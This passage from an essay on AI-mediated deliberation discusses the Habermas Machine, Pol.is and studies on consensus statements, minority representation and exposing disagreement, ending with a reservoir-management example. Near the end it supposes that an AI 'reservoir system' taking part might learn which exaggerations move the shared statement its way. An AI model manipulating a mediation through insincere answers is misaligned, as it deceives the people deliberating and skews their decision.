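The procedure can't easily distinguish shared agreement from agreement that depends on reading the same words differently. For example, a statement might say that the retirement age should rise only if workers in demanding jobs have proper protection. One person takes "demanding" to mean building work, and another thinks it includes teaching. Both rank the statement highly, and neither criticises it, because people can object only to problems they notice. The predicted election gives this statement the same score as one that everybody reads in the same way. The shift in people's answers to the separate sentences is evidence that the machine did more than find agreeable words. But those sentences were also short and general, and nobody had to apply the statements to a real case.

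*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes the related criticism that high rankings show that participants liked a statement, not that they deliberated successfully. It recommends a test based on the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how far people agree about the relevant considerations with how far they agree about what to do. If two people choose the same policy for unrelated reasons, their score is low.

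The supporters of the endangered species in Sunstein's example would get a low score too, although there is nothing wrong with their agreement. The index is useful for finding agreements that may break down later, but it can't show whether the participants know about that risk. A more direct test would be to ask each participant separately what the statement implies for a particular case, such as a teacher aged 64, and then show everyone the answers.

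*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas didn't think people should steer their discussions towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection when they wrote that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, even though they still disagree with parts of the statement.

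Larger groups may be harder to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than other people's. These models were writing summaries and had not been specially trained as mediators, so the result doesn't contradict the one from groups of five. Still, the protection of minorities seen in those small groups may not carry over to a whole city.

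### Stating the disagreement

The machine's developers discuss some of these problems in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They warn that seeking the endorsement of a very large group could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages that people can inspect. They also suggest that the machine could write statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" to prepare for a vote or a negotiation.

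Other designs start with the disagreement. Pol.is, an online platform that *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts with the Habermas Machine, lets people vote on each other's statements and then groups them by how they voted, so everyone can see where the divisions are. In an essay for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, the peacebuilder Lena Slachmuijlder argues that AI systems should point out tensions and competing values instead of smoothing them over. She favours a standard from the researcher Jonathan Stray, under which a text succeeds if people on opposing sides agree that it represents them fairly, even if they still disagree. This would be a stricter test than a high average ranking, but two people can agree that a sentence represents them fairly and still read it differently.

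Exposing a disagreement can harm the person who holds the less popular view. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways for an AI system to help junior members of a group. The system either posted only its own counterarguments or also paraphrased objections that junior members had sent privately. Posting only its own counterarguments appeared safer, and it made junior members more satisfied and less marginalised without making them feel less safe. A mediator can therefore sometimes bring a disagreement into the open without passing on private comments.

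All these mediators work between people and depend on honest answers. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine relies on participants to state their opinions sincerely, and that some could learn to manipulate it with practice. If the reservoir system took part, it might be quicker than the councillors to learn which exaggerations moved the statement in its favour.

If the answers are honest, a statement of where the council and the system agree and disagree would suit the reservoir well. They want the same releases in any week that starts with the reservoir at least 45 per cent full. Below that level, in a week without rain, they disagree about whether the farms should go short of water. They could write down both facts and agree to settle the question if the level falls to 55 per cent, which would give them two weeks to argue before anyone had to close a gate.
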